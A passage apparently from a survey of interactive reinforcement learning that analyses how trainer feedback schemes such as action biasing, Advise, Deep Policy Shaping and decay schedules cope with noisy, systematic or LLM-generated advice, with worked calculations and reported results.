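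A designer with a real trainer can't try many values of β and keep the best. Knox and Stone therefore also looked at how badly each scheme did at its worst β, how wide the range of helpful values was, and whether any one value worked on both tasks. The ranking was the same. Action biasing and control sharing did best, with no clear winner between them, followed by Q augmentation and then reward shaping. They concluded that feedback works best when it directly affects the choice of action, and works worse the more it alters the value update. Q augmentation's middle rank fits this conclusion, since it does both.

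This ranking doesn't match the theoretical guarantees. In a finite task, Q augmentation is equivalent to the state-action potentials of Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan, which leave the optimal policy unchanged. Mountain Car and Cart Pole have continuous states, so the equivalence is only approximate there. Action biasing with SARSA has no such guarantee while β stays above zero, but it did better than Q augmentation. Preserving the optimal policy in the long run seems to have helped little over a few hundred episodes.

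The survey *Reinforcement learning with human advice* (2020) also finds that shaping the policy generally works better than shaping rewards or values, but it is not independent support because its evidence includes Knox and Stone's experiments. Those experiments also provide little evidence about bad feedback, since the trainers were trying to help and nobody added errors to their feedback.

### Treating feedback as evidence

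In *Policy Shaping*, Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013) added errors to the simulated feedback and introduced a scheme called Advise. After the agent takes an action, the trainer labels it "right" or "wrong". Advise uses these labels to calculate the probability that the action is optimal, and never converts them into a reward or a value.

The calculation assumes that the trainer knows the right answer, but that noise flips each label independently with probability 1 − C. Suppose an action has received r "right" labels and w "wrong" ones. If the action is optimal, the probability of that set of labels is C^r (1−C)^w. If it isn't, the probability is (1−C)^r C^w. An agent that considered both possibilities equally likely beforehand gets, by Bayes' rule,

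P(optimal) = C^r (1−C)^w / [ C^r (1−C)^w + (1−C)^r C^w ]

Dividing the top and bottom by C^w (1−C)^w leaves

P(optimal) = C^Δ / [ C^Δ + (1−C)^Δ ], where Δ = r − w

Only the difference between the counts of "right" and "wrong" labels matters. With C = 0.8, one net "right" gives a probability of 80%, two give 94% and three give 98%. With C = 0.5, the probability is always 50%. If C is below 0.5, a "right" label lowers the probability, so the formula inverts a lying trainer's labels, provided the designer has entered the correct C.

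This version allows several actions in a state to be optimal. Griffith and colleagues instead assumed that the trainer has exactly one in mind, which makes praise for one action evidence against the others. The probability of action a is then proportional to

C^Δₐ (1−C)^(sum of Δ over all the other actions)

Factors common to all actions cancel, leaving each action with a weight of [C/(1−C)]^Δₐ. At C = 0.8, each net "right" multiplies an action's weight by 4 and each net "wrong" divides it by 4.

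Advise combines these weights with what the agent has learned from environment reward. Griffith and colleagues' agent used Bayesian Q-learning, which keeps a probability distribution for each action's value instead of a single number. The agent estimates the probability that each action is best by drawing values from these distributions many times and counting how often each action has the highest value. Advise multiplies these probabilities by the feedback weights and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the cliff agent's own experience gives moving right a 60% chance of being best and moving up 40%, and the nervous trainer has labelled moving right "wrong" once. Multiplying by the feedback weights gives 0.6 × ¼ = 0.15 for moving right and leaves moving up at 0.4, so after rescaling the agent moves right 27% of the time and up 73%.

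C is the only parameter to set. There is no β to tune, because any given number of labels has less effect as the agent becomes more certain.

### Advise with an unreliable trainer

Griffith and colleagues tested Advise on two small games. Pac-Man had a 5 × 5 grid with two food pellets and one ghost, and Frogger had a 4 × 4 grid with two cars and two water hazards. The agent gained 500 points for winning and lost 500 for dying. The simulated trainer used a table of optimal actions filled in by hand. Where a state had more than one optimal action, they took 10 points off the extra ones so that only one remained optimal, as Advise assumes.

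The scores below are averages over 500 runs of 300 episodes. A score of 0 means the same total reward as Bayesian Q-learning with no trainer, and gains and losses are fractions of the maximum possible reward. Each cell gives Pac-Man first and Frogger second. (The header of the published table swaps the L and C values for two of the cases. The values here follow the paper's text and graphs.)

| Scheme | Perfect: L = 1, C = 1 | Inconsistent: L = 1, C = 0.55 | Infrequent: L = 0.1, C = 1 | Moderate: L = 0.5, C = 0.8 |
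|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action biasing | 0.58 / 0.16 | −0.33 / 0.05 | 0.16 / 0.04 | 0.25 / 0.09 |
| Control sharing | 0.34 / 0.07 | −2.87 / −0.32 | 0.01 / 0.02 | −0.18 / 0.01 |
| Reward shaping | 0.54 / 0.11 | −0.47 / 0.00 | 0.14 / 0.03 | 0.17 / 0.05 |
| Advise | 0.77 / 0.45 | −0.01 / 0.02 | 0.21 / 0.16 | 0.13 / 0.22 |

With the inconsistent trainer, Advise's performance declined only moderately in both games, while the other three schemes fell well below the baseline in Pac-Man. Control sharing did by far the worst. Its influence weight rose by 1 with each label and fell by only 0.001 on each step without one, so a single label gave the trainer's choice full control, which took 1,000 steps to fade. This trainer labeled every action and was right only 55% of the time.

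The comparison favours Advise, however, because Griffith and colleagues gave it the true value of C in every case. At C = 0.55, each label multiplies an action's weight by only 0.55/0.45, or 1.22, so Advise almost ignored this trainer. The researchers took the other schemes' settings from the perfect case and kept them when the trainer got worse. Part of the gap therefore comes from knowing the error rate, which could help other schemes too.

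Griffith and colleagues tested this by varying how many points action biasing assigned to each label. In Pac-Man, 1,000 points beat the baseline with the moderate trainer but fell far below it with the inconsistent one, for whom the best value was zero. This confirms that the right setting depends on the quality of the feedback. They tried only 0, 500 and 1,000 points besides the 100 in the table, so they didn't find out whether action biasing with a small positive value could match Advise.

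In Frogger, any label worth more than 1 point sent the reward shaping agent into endless loops, so Griffith and colleagues used 1 point in a game where winning was worth 500. Reward shaping's score of 0.00 with the inconsistent trainer may only reflect how little the feedback counted. In Pac-Man they could use 100 points because the agent went back and forth between two squares only until the ghost came near.

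With the moderate trainer in Pac-Man, action biasing outscored Advise, 0.25 to 0.13. Griffith and colleagues argue that feedback was frequent enough in this case for action biasing's overreliance on it to push the agent towards the goal without trapping it.

### Getting the consistency wrong

Nobody knows a real trainer's consistency, C, exactly, so Griffith and colleagues also tested Advise with wrong estimates of it. The trainer commented half the time with a true consistency of 0.8, and the agent assumed 0.55, 0.8 or 1.0. With an estimate of 0.55, the agent learned about as fast as it would have with no trainer. With 1.0, it learned faster than with the correct value.

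Overestimating C probably helps because of the test conditions. An agent that assumes C = 1 always takes the action with the best label count, and at a true consistency of 0.8 the majority of 11 independent labels is right about 99% of the time. In a small grid over 300 episodes, the agent collects that many labels for most of the states that matter. Griffith and colleagues warn that an overestimate can produce a suboptimal policy, especially if feedback is rare, and recommend a value just above the true one.

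Larger errors in the assumed consistency, C, do more harm. *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills* (2021) repeated the Pac-Man test with single trainers of varying consistency who commented on one action in five, while the agent assumed C = 0.8 throughout. It reports that performance suffered severely where the assumption was wrong. Trainers with a consistency below 0.5 are the dangerous ones because most of their labels are wrong. If the true consistency is 0.2, four labels out of five point the wrong way and the agent's formula multiplies the odds by 4 each time, so more feedback makes the agent more certain of the wrong action. In the same paper, having the agent estimate C as it learns removes most of this problem for trainers who are reliably wrong.

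### When the trainer repeats a mistake

Griffith and colleagues argue that Advise will eventually learn the optimal policy from feedback alone, as long as L is above zero and C is not 0.5. Their argument requires errors in the feedback to be independent, because repetition doesn't average out systematic errors.

Suppose a trainer is right about 80% of actions and always gives the same action the same label. Repeating a label then adds no information, so after ten "wrong" labels for an action, the odds that it is optimal should still be 1 to 4, as they were after the first. Advise treats the ten labels as independent observations and divides the odds by 4 each time. The result is 1 to 4^10, or about one in a million, which overstates the evidence by a factor of 262,144.

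An agent will rarely collect ten "wrong" labels for one action, because each label makes it less likely to try that action again. But a "right" label for the alternative lowers the odds of the action just as much, and the agent receives one on nearly every visit. If the nervous trainer at the cliff labels moving right "wrong" once and then labels moving up "right" on the next nine visits, the odds of moving right over moving up also fall to about one in a million. This would happen early in a run of 300 episodes.

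After that, environment reward can do little to correct the mistake, because an agent whose own experience favors neither move will move right only about once in a million visits. The label counts don't fade when the trainer leaves, so this lock-in is worse than in the action-biasing agent, which recovers as soon as β drops.

Advise is most vulnerable to systematic error at the start of learning, which is when people most want to help. An agent that has already learned the task before the trainer arrives may be so sure that moving right is best that moving up never wins in its random draws. Its estimated probability for moving up is then exactly zero, so the product stays zero however much the trainer praises that move.

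Griffith and colleagues' experiments could not reveal any of this, because their simulated trainers flipped each label independently. Capping the counts would limit the damage. If Δ stayed between −3 and 3, the odds between two actions at C = 0.8 would never fall below 1 to 4,096. But the agent would be less protected against random slips, since it could no longer use long runs of labels to outweigh them.

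### Policy shaping with neural networks

Counting labels also fails in tasks with continuous states, because the agent almost never returns to exactly the same state. Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz introduced Deep Policy Shaping in *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces*. It replaces the counts with a neural network that predicts from the state whether each action is optimal.

The designer supplies C here too, and it enters through the loss function, the quantity that training minimises. If the network's probability for an action is y and the trainer labels the action "right", the loss is

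−log [ yC + (1 − y)(1 − C) ]

With C = 1 this is the usual loss for yes-or-no predictions, and it grows without limit as y approaches 0. With C = 0.8 it never exceeds −log 0.2, or about 1.6, so a single label that contradicts a confident prediction has a limited effect. But if the trainer says the same thing every time, the loss is lowest when the network agrees completely, so the network can still learn a systematic error. It may also extend that error to similar states where the trainer gave no feedback. As a safeguard, Wei and colleagues force the predictions into a range around 0.5 that narrows on a fixed schedule. With the fastest schedule they tried, the range narrows to between 0.25 and 0.75 after about 23,000 steps, and the agent then gives a fully condemned action at least a third of the weight of a fully approved one.

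Wei and colleagues tested the method on a simulated two-jointed arm that earns a reward only when its tip is very close to a target. The simulated trainer was a deep Q-network (DQN), a form of Q-learning that uses a neural network, which had already learned the task. It gave feedback for the first 10,000 steps, and the researchers flipped each label with a probability of 0, 0.25 or 0.4. They compared Deep Policy Shaping with DQN-TAMER, a neural-network version of TAMER+RL whose weighting does not depend on how accurate the feedback is. They ran both with tuned settings (the best of ten random choices) and untuned settings (the average of 100 random choices). The table converts their totals into gains or losses relative to a DQN with no trainer.

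| Correct labels | Deep Policy Shaping, tuned | DQN-TAMER, tuned | Deep Policy Shaping, untuned | DQN-TAMER, untuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | +35% | +25% | +16% | +5% |
| 75% | +15% | +1% | +4% | +1% |
| 60% | +6% | +11% | −2% | −6% |

The untuned results are more realistic, because tuning took a hundred runs, ten for each of ten settings, and no human trainer would complete that many sessions. With untuned settings and 60% correct labels, DQN-TAMER did significantly worse than the DQN alone. Deep Policy Shaping did not, so it met the standard of graceful degradation. With 75% correct labels, neither method differed significantly from the DQN.

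The tuned results look noisier. DQN-TAMER gained more from labels that were 60% correct than from labels that were 75% correct, which is hard to explain except by luck in the search for settings. Both methods had ten chances to find a good setting, while the plain DQN had one, so the tuned gains are probably somewhat overstated.

### How consistent does advice have to be?

In *Improving interactive reinforcement learning* (2019), Cruz, Magg and colleagues varied how often the trainer gave advice, how consistent the advice was and how often the learner followed it. A simulated robot had to wipe both halves of a table with a sponge while moving a cup out of the way. It received a reward of 1 for finishing, −1 for a mistake that ended the episode, such as grasping one object while holding another, and −0.01 for any other step. The trainer was another program that had already learned the task,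 and it suggested actions before the robot moved. Cruz and colleagues call this policy shaping, but in the terms used here it is control sharing, because the robot either carries out the suggestion or chooses its own action.

When the trainer gave advice on a quarter of the steps, perfect advice helped a lot, even if the robot obeyed only one suggestion in four. Advice with C = 0.95 was nearly as good as perfect advice, but with C = 0.8 the robot did about as well as it did alone. Giving more advice didn't make up for poor advice, and at C = 0.75 performance fell slightly as the trainer gave advice more often. When advice was poor, robots that usually ignored it did much better than robots that always obeyed.

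The gap between useless and nearly perfect is narrow because a single wrong suggestion can be enough to end the episode. An obedient robot that gets advice on a quarter of its steps carries out a wrong suggestion on 5% of all steps at C = 0.8, and on 1.25% at C = 0.95. Over 20 steps, the chance of carrying out at least one wrong suggestion is 64% at C = 0.8 and 22% at C = 0.95.

Advise gained from a trainer with C = 0.8, while Cruz and colleagues' robot gained nothing. The two were tested on different games, but they also handle errors differently. Advise pools all the labels for an action, so random errors cancel out over repeated visits. The robot acts on each suggestion immediately and keeps no record of earlier ones. No single level of consistency therefore makes feedback useful to every agent. Pooling becomes a risk when errors are systematic, because Advise can become locked in to an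 error, while the robot can't because it keeps no record.

Cruz and colleagues also compared two trainers with different experience, which introduced a more natural kind of systematic error than flipped labels. One had specialised in the shorter of two ways to clean the table and earned a total reward of 333 over 3,000 training episodes. The other had practised both ways about equally and earned −13. Despite its higher reward, the specialist was the worse trainer. Its learners did only slightly better than robots with no trainer, while the all-rounder's learners improved faster and earned more. The specialist had never visited some of the states its learners reached, so its preferences there were arbitrary, and because its values no longer changed, it would make the same arbitrary suggestion each time. The comparison used only one trainer of each type, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't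 show how common it is.

### Correct advice that does harm

The experiments so far measure bad feedback by how often it disagrees with the optimal policy, but a trainer can also do damage with advice that is always correct. Golivand, Shindo and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Allied Relational Reinforcement Learning*, found a case in the Atari game Kangaroo, in which a mother kangaroo climbs ladders to reach her baby. They had removed all the threats from the game, and the agent could learn it well without help. Then they added a rule to go up whenever the kangaroo was on a ladder.

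Applying the rule by raising the learned value of going up above the values of the other actions made the agent climb down ladders so that it could climb back up. For example, suppose walking on from the top of a ladder is worth 10 and the discount factor is 0.9, so that being on the rung just below should be worth 9. If the rule raises the rung's value to 15, stepping back down onto it appears to be worth 0.9 × 15 = 13.5. That is more than 10, so the agent steps down, obeys the rule by climbing up, and repeats. If the rule affected only the choice of action on the ladder, the rung would keep its value of 9, stepping back would be worth 8.1, and the agent would walk on.

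The trainer's consistency in this case is 1, at least on the ladders, and estimating C more accurately would not have helped. The problem is that the advice changes values that other states learn from, which Knox and Stone warned against in their comparison.

Golivand and colleagues measured less damage than the story suggests. They asked the language model GPT-5 for rules a good player would follow, and counted how many the trained agent satisfied. The agent satisfied all three rules without advice, with reward shaping alone and with the ladder rule alone. It satisfied only two when the ladder rule and reward shaping were combined. When they put a hostile monkey back into the game, the agent satisfied one rule out of four in every set-up, so the advice made no difference. An agent that could ask for advice up to three times, in the states where it was least certain, satisfied three of the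 four, and all four if the expert also said which features of the situation mattered. The expert's answers were good, so this result is better evidence about the timing and scope of advice than about coping with errors.

### Advice written by a language model

A language model can now take the trainer's place at almost no cost, but its advice varies in quality. In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM-Generated (Suboptimal) Demonstrations*, Kadkol and Wong (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 write its advice as short programs that recommend an action in each situation. Some programs went in circles or alternated between the same few actions.

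To control the quality, Kadkol and Wong took a faultless program for a task in which the agent has to fetch a key, unlock a door, put down the key and collect a box from the next room. The agent earns a reward only if it completes the whole sequence. They divided the program into eight skills, selected five of them, and made 15 damaged versions by replacing one or two of those five with random actions.

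The agent, a DQN, used the advice both before and during learning. It first used the program's attempts at the task to set its starting values, and Kadkol and Wong compared two ways of doing this. During learning, the program chose 25% of the actions at first and 2.5% later, which is control sharing with a fixed schedule.

- A direct warm start trains the agent on the actions in the program's successful attempts, so the agent begins by imitating the program, mistakes included.
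- A value warm start estimates only how promising each state is when something like the program is in charge, and gives every action in that state the same starting value. The agent begins with no preference between actions.

With the value warm start, most agents with one damaged skill reached a score of about 0.9 within 500,000 steps. Damage to the box-finding skill mattered most. The program alone scored about 0.2 with that skill missing, and the agent needed nearly the whole run of 2 million steps to catch up with the others. With two damaged skills, most agents reached high scores within 1 to 1.5 million steps, but the worst combination levelled off at around 0.6.

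Most agents with the direct warm start scored high at first, then collapsed to nearly zero between 500,000 and 1 million steps. By the end, most agents with one damaged skill had recovered to between 0.4 and 0.7. Scores collapsed even when the program was only slightly damaged, so bad advice can't be the whole cause. Kadkol and Wong attribute the collapse to learning that erased the imitated behaviour before the agent had found anything to replace it. Reward shaping caused a similar collapse in Mountain Car after expert trainers left.

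In a separate test of the direct warm start, Kadkol and Wong wrote bad, good and best programs by hand to imitate the range of quality they had seen from the language model. On two simpler tasks, the agents reached about the same level whichever program they started from. On the task with the key and the box, the agent that started from the bad program never got much above 0.1, while the other two kept improving.

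The tests with damaged skills are less demanding than they look, for two reasons. First, a DQN without advice scored nearly zero on this task throughout, so even terrible advice could hardly have lowered its score. In Pac-Man, the agent learned well alone, so bad advice could have made it worse. Second, the damage was random, and random actions near a key or a door often succeed eventually. With either the key-grasping or the door-opening skill removed, the program alone still scored about 0.88. A program that always walked away from the box would be a harder test, and closer to the circling that Kadkol and Wong saw in the language model's own failures.

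## Reducing the trainer's influence over time

If designers can't tell in advance how good a trainer will be, they can let the trainer guide the agent at first and then lower β as learning goes on. This limits how long the trainer's mistakes can affect the agent, but it also limits the effect of good advice, because most schedules lower β without checking whether the trainer was right.

### A fixed factor per episode

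The simplest schedule multiplies β by a constant slightly below 1 after each episode. Knox and Stone did this for every scheme except Q augmentation in their 2012 experiments with frozen TAMER models.

In the two-state example, the trainer mistakenly praises going back, and an action-biasing agent goes back as long as β exceeds about 0.887. If β starts at 10 and is multiplied by 0.99 after each episode, it takes 242 episodes to fall below the threshold. With a factor of 0.9999, it takes about 24,000. The starting value matters less than the factor. At 0.99, starting from 100 instead of 10 adds only 229 episodes.

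A delay of a few hundred episodes can last thousands of moves, because an episode ends only when the agent enters the goal and the mistaken praise keeps it away. With ε = 0.1, the agent enters the goal on about one visit to B in twenty, so an episode that starts in A lasts 40 moves on average instead of two. The 242 episodes then take nearly 10,000 moves. If the agent never explored and the designer set no time limit, the first episode would go on forever and β would stay at 10. Lowering β at every step instead of after each episode avoids this problem.

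A smaller factor ends the mistaken trainer's influence sooner, after 23 episodes at 0.9, but it can also end a competent trainer's influence too soon. Suppose a competent trainer gives H = 3 for entering the goal, while the agent starts with a value of −20 for the goal and −10 for circling. With a step size of 0.01, the agent has to enter the goal 54 times before its own value for the goal exceeds its value for circling. The trainer's influence lasts long enough at a factor of 0.99, but at 0.9 it runs out after 15 visits. The agent still values the goal at about −17 at that point, so it returns to circling.

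### Late feedback and absent trainers

*DQN-TAMER* (Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2018) lowers the trainer's influence at every step. Its agent learns action values Q with a DQN and a feedback model H with a neural-network version of TAMER. It takes the action with the highest α_q Q + α_h H, which is action biasing with β = α_h/α_q. Both weights start at 1, and the agent multiplies α_h by 0.9999 after each step.

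Arakawa and colleagues studied how agents cope with feedback that comes late or stops altogether. In an 8 × 8 maze, their simulated trainer reacted immediately 30% of the time, one step late 60% of the time and two steps late 10% of the time. The agent assumed that all three delays were equally likely. A DQN that added the feedback to its reward beat a plain DQN when feedback was immediate, but only did about as well as the plain DQN when feedback was late. DQN-TAMER coped better with late and infrequent feedback.

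In another test, the trainer left after 30 episodes. An agent that learned only from feedback stopped improving, while DQN-TAMER kept improving from environment reward and outperformed the other methods in both the maze and a taxi game. The decay probably contributed little to this result. If the episodes averaged 100 steps, α_h would still have been 0.74 when the trainer left, so the feedback model would have kept most of its influence.

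The decay would also be slow to correct a trainer's mistakes. The simulated trainer approved of any move that shortened the distance to the goal, measured along the grid as if there were no walls, so it would be systematically wrong wherever a wall forces a detour. Each step in the maze gives a reward of −0.01, so a wrong move and the move back reduce the total reward by 0.02, while H differs by 2 between an approved move and a disapproved one. Ignoring discounting, α_h has to fall to 0.01 before the agent overrules such a trainer, which takes about 46,000 steps.

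Arakawa and colleagues also trained a small robot car, using a camera and software to read a person's facial expressions as praise or criticism. The software misread about 15% of the expressions, but the car still learned to get through a maze. They presented this as a demonstration and did not compare it with a car that learned without feedback. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021), a survey, rates the gains in the simulated tests as slight. It adds that real feedback is biased towards praise, depends on the agent's current behaviour and changes over time, traits the simulated trainer did not reproduce.

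### A counter for each state and action

A single time-based schedule lowers the trainer's influence in every state at once, even one the trainer has just commented on. In the schemes they compared with Advise, Griffith and colleagues applied their rule separately to each state-action pair, adding 1 to its weight for each label and subtracting 0.001 for each step without one. In the two-state example, ten labels for going back would raise that action's weight to 10, and it would take 9,114 steps without another label for the weight to fall below 0.887. If labels for going back arrive more often than about once in a thousand steps, the weight keeps growing.

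Griffith and colleagues tuned these constants on the small Pac-Man and Frogger grids, then kept them for a 6 × 6 Frogger grid with four cars and 33,360 states. They simulated the trainer by running Bayesian Q-learning 500 times for 50,000 episodes and taking the highest-valued action in each state. The trainer commented half the time, and 80% of its comments were right. Over 160 runs of 50,000 episodes, Advise still learned faster than the agent without a trainer. Action biasing, control sharing and reward shaping did almost exactly as well as the agent without a trainer.

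This happens because the game is so large. If the agent visited all the states equally often, it would take about 33,000 steps to return to the same one, but a single label fades after 1,000. Real visits are less even, but in most states the label would still expire before the agent could use it. Griffith and colleagues conclude that the weight needs to start higher and fall more slowly in a larger game. For a label to last 33,360 steps, the weight could fall by no more than 0.00003 per step, and wrong labels would last just as long.

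This failure was harmless by the standard of graceful degradation, but it threw away feedback that was mostly correct, and a designer who tested only the small game would not have foreseen it. Advise avoided the problem because its label counts never decay.

### Influence that follows recent training

Trainers may want to step in after the agent has been learning for a while, but a fixed decay factor leaves them little influence by then. If β starts at 10 and is multiplied by 0.99 after each episode, it is about 0.07 by episode 500. Knox and Stone designed their eligibility module for this case. It raises β in parts of the task where the trainer has recently been active and lets it fall when the trainer stops giving feedback.

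The agent describes its current state and action with a list of features f, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1. In a continuous task, each feature responds most strongly near one point, so similar situations activate the same features. The module keeps a trace eᵢ for each feature, also between 0 and 1, and updates it as follows:

- While training is on: eᵢ ← min(1, eᵢ + a fᵢ)
- While training is off: eᵢ ← d eᵢ, with d slightly below 1

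The influence weight is then

β = c (e·f) / ‖f‖₁

where e·f multiplies each trace by its feature and adds up the results, and ‖f‖₁ is the sum of the features. β is therefore c times a weighted average of the traces. Suppose there are two features, the trainer has covered only the first, and the traces are 1 and 0. With c = 100, a situation with features (0.9, 0.1) gets a β of 90, and one with features (0.1, 0.9) gets 10. Knox and Stone set a to 0.2, so five training steps with a fully active feature take its trace from 0 to 1.

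They called the combined method simultaneous TAMER+RL and tested it with action biasing and control sharing. On Mountain Car, human training lasted for the first 16 episodes, or for 12 after 20 episodes of SARSA alone. On Cart Pole, it lasted for the first 12 episodes, or for 8 after 25 episodes of SARSA alone. Both schemes outperformed SARSA on both tasks. Even in the weakest case, control sharing on Cart Pole with a late start, the agent earned almost twice as much reward as SARSA.

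One of the two researchers did all the training. Every run needed a new session of 8 to 15 minutes, so each condition had only three runs, too few to show statistical significance. Knox and Stone also asked whether a trainer who arrives late should keep what the agent has already learned or start from scratch. Keeping it did better in three of four comparisons and about equally well in the fourth. They call this conclusive, which is too strong for three runs per condition. The trainer was also an expert who was trying to help, so the experiments didn't test recovery from mistakes.

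Knox and Stone write that the module leaves the agent to learn from environment reward alone "in the limit", but this is true only if training eventually stops. In the two-state example, with a separate feature for each state and action, c = 10 and d = 0.99, β is 10 once a mistaken trainer has raised the going-back trace to 1. If the trainer then switches training off, β falls below 0.887 after 242 steps. If training continues, β stays at 10 and the agent goes back whenever it isn't exploring, however long it runs. Even one training step in every hundred, at a moment when the agent is going back, keeps β above 1.1 permanently.

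While training is switched on, the decay also stops across the whole task. If a trainer gives bad advice in one part of the task and then moves to another, the bad advice stays at full strength until the training session ends. The traces depend on whether training is on, not on how often the trainer presses a button, so a trainer who leaves it on without giving feedback still increases the influence of the existing feedback model.

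People tend to give less feedback over time, so a module that ties the trainer's influence to recent feedback may end that influence in practice. Knox and Stone doubted that anyone could prove such a module correct without brittle assumptions about the trainer. Repeatedly reducing the influence by a fixed factor guarantees that environment reward eventually determines the agent's behavior, even if the trainer never leaves, but it also prevents a trainer who returns with a good correction from having much effect.

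### Storing advice and reusing it less often

In *Persistent Rule-based Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Bignold, Cruz and colleagues, 2021), the agent keeps the trainer's advice but consults it less often over time. When the trainer recommends an action, the agent takes it and stores it with the current state. On later visits to that state without new advice, it repeats the stored action with 80% probability and otherwise makes its own ε-greedy choice. The probability of reuse falls by 5% per episode. If that means five percentage points, the agent stops reusing advice after 16 episodes. If it means 5% of the current value, the probability is still about 10% after 40 episodes.

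Storing feedback greatly reduces the trainer's work, but it can make errors worse. The simulated trainers did not comment again on anything they had already covered, so a single random error could make the agent repeat a mistake every time it returned to the same situation.

Bignold and colleagues tested this on Mountain Car, divided into 400 states, with 100 runs per agent. One trainer gave advice at 47% of opportunities and was right 95% of the time, rates taken from an earlier study of people. An agent that always followed its stored advice beat unassisted Q-learning at first, but got worse as wrong advice built up, until the car could no longer build enough momentum to climb the hill. The agent with the decay stored about 255 recommendations, of which about 13 would have been wrong, and stayed ahead of both. With the same trainer, an agent that used each recommendation only once needed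 about 135,000 of them and learned more slowly than the agent with the decay.

With a trainer who was right only 47% of the time, the agent that stored advice did worse than the one that used it once, because it repeated the wrong actions more often. The decay didn't help enough either when trainers gave praise or criticism that was right 24% of the time. Agents trained this way never solved the task, with or without storage. The trainer's feedback was added to the reward, so it could leave errors in the action values even after the agent stopped reusing it.

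A trainer whose praise and criticism were right only 48% of the time still helped an agent with storage learn faster than it would have alone. Bignold and colleagues point out that the decay lets the agent eventually disregard wrong feedback. That would explain why the feedback did no lasting harm, but not why the agent learned faster.

The trainer's influence can decay too slowly even when the trainer has useful knowledge. When trainers gave advice only for the bottom of the valley in Mountain Car, the agents ended up performing worse than unassisted ones, and Bignold and colleagues suspected that the agents had not yet learned to ignore the advice. In a driving simulation, advice that avoided obstacles but ignored speed helped the agents drive further and earn more reward. Incomplete advice can therefore be useful, but this result does not show whether the agents learned to overrule it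 where speed mattered.

In continuous tasks, storing advice by exact state works as poorly as counting labels. Nguyen, Cruz and Dazeley (2021), in *A Broad-persistent Advising Approach for Deep Interactive Reinforcement Learning in Robotic Environments*, grouped similar states into clusters and stored one action per cluster. They tested this on Cart Pole with five runs per condition and only three clusters, so advice given in one position could apply to a large part of the task. With the trainer who was right 95% of the time, the agent that stored advice settled on a good policy about 100 episodes earlier than the one that didn't. Both agents did worse than an agent with no trainer when the trainer was right only 47% of the time, and many of their runs never settled.

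Nguyen and colleagues write that the 80% probability falls by 5% per step, not per episode. At that rate, the agent would stop reusing advice within seconds. They acknowledge that the agent retains advice for only a few steps, and warn that retaining it longer with so few clusters would produce many incorrect suggestions.

Liang and Cruz (2026), in *Broad-Persistent Advising in Interactive Reinforcement Learning via Latent State Encoding*, replaced the clusters with a neural network that compresses the last 16 states into a list of numbers, called a latent state. The agent stores the advice with that latent state. Later, it looks up the five most similar latent states above a similarity threshold and takes a majority vote of their actions, or an average if actions are continuous. It reuses the result only if the five actions agree closely enough. The probability of reusing advice still starts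 at 80% but falls more slowly.

Over nine runs per method, the agents learned faster at the start of training than those using the earlier methods, but their performance suffered in later episodes on Inverted Pendulum, a version of Cart Pole with continuous forces. Liang and Cruz attribute this to averaged advice that no longer suited the situation. On a simulated four-legged robot, a lower similarity threshold made the agent reuse advice more often and do better early on, but kept it from settling on a good policy. The trainer in these tests gave advice half the time and was always right, but the agent made mistakes by applying that advice in the wrong states, and slow decay prolonged those mistakes.

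Liang and Cruz also tested the method with a trainer who was right 90% of the time, and found it about as sensitive to errors as the other methods. They suggest using a faster decay or consulting fewer memories as training goes on. Some of the early gain may come from training the network on the teacher's actions rather than from the stored advice.

### Schedules tested in 2025 and 2026

Much of the recent work on decay uses a trained model as the trainer. *Teacher-Guided Policy Optimization for On-Policy Reasoning Distillation under Large Policy Divergence* (2026) compares four schedules for a teacher guiding a language model on reasoning tasks. Lowering the teacher's weight from 0.002 to zero over 200 steps gave the highest final reward. A constant weight did well at first but levelled off early, and a decay that lasted until the end of training also did worse. Starting at 0.02 and reaching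 zero over the same 200 steps held back early rewards.

Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Guide, Then Let Go*, made the decay depend on the student's progress. They first train a teacher on the task and record its score. The weight on the teacher's guidance is

λ = max(1 − student's recent score / teacher's score, 0)

If the teacher scored 0.6 and the student averages 0.3, λ is 0.5. Once the student's average reaches the teacher's score, the guidance stops permanently. The guidance rewards the student for choosing words to which the teacher assigns high probability, so unlike action biasing, it changes what the student learns as well as what it does.

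The tests covered simulated household tasks, online shopping and science experiments. The table gives average success rates in percent, with model sizes in billions of parameters.

| Teacher and student | Teacher alone | Student, reward only | Constant guidance | Preset decay | Decay by progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 and 7 | 40.9 | 53.0 | 39.1 | 49.7 | 64.8 |
| 1.5 and 14 | 40.9 | 61.9 | 40.9 | 47.7 | 66.3 |
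| 3 and 7 | 50.8 | 53.0 | 51.2 | 61.2 | 64.7 |

Constant guidance led to lock-in on a large scale. The students finished within two points of their teachers, even though they would have done better with no teacher. Reducing the guidance on a preset schedule helped students of the stronger teacher and hurt students of the weaker one, which supports the objection that a schedule chosen in advance can suit only some trainers. The figures come from three evaluations of each finished student, so they don't measure how much the results would vary between training runs.

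Decay by progress assumes that the teacher's score is a good guide to when its advice stops being useful. Cruz and colleagues' table-cleaning specialist scored highly but was a poor trainer, which casts doubt on this assumption. If bad advice held a student at half the teacher's score, λ would stay at 0.5 and the teacher would keep advising indefinitely.

Studies with people give less consistent results on whether the trainer's influence should fall at all. In *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025), software detects from a person's brain activity when they notice the agent making an error, and the agent adds this feedback to its reward. A weight of 0.3 worked best. At 0.4 and above, agents improved early but levelled off or declined later, probably because the higher weight amplified noise in the signal. In *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement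 Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025), which also uses brain signals, a weight of 0.7 instead beat 0.1 and 0.4, especially late in training. The paper proposes starting with a low weight and raising it, so that the agent explores first and follows human preferences later. That could help when the environment reward leaves something out, as with the owner who objects to the robot shoving chairs. But if the trainer is mistaken and the reward is correct, the mistake would get the most weight at the end of training.

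Other systems keep using the trainer's feedback after the trainer leaves. In GUIDE, a framework described in *Pref-GUIDE* (2025), a model trained on the trainer's ratings then guides the agent instead. Unless something else reduces that model's influence, the trainer's departure doesn't help the agent recover from bad feedback.

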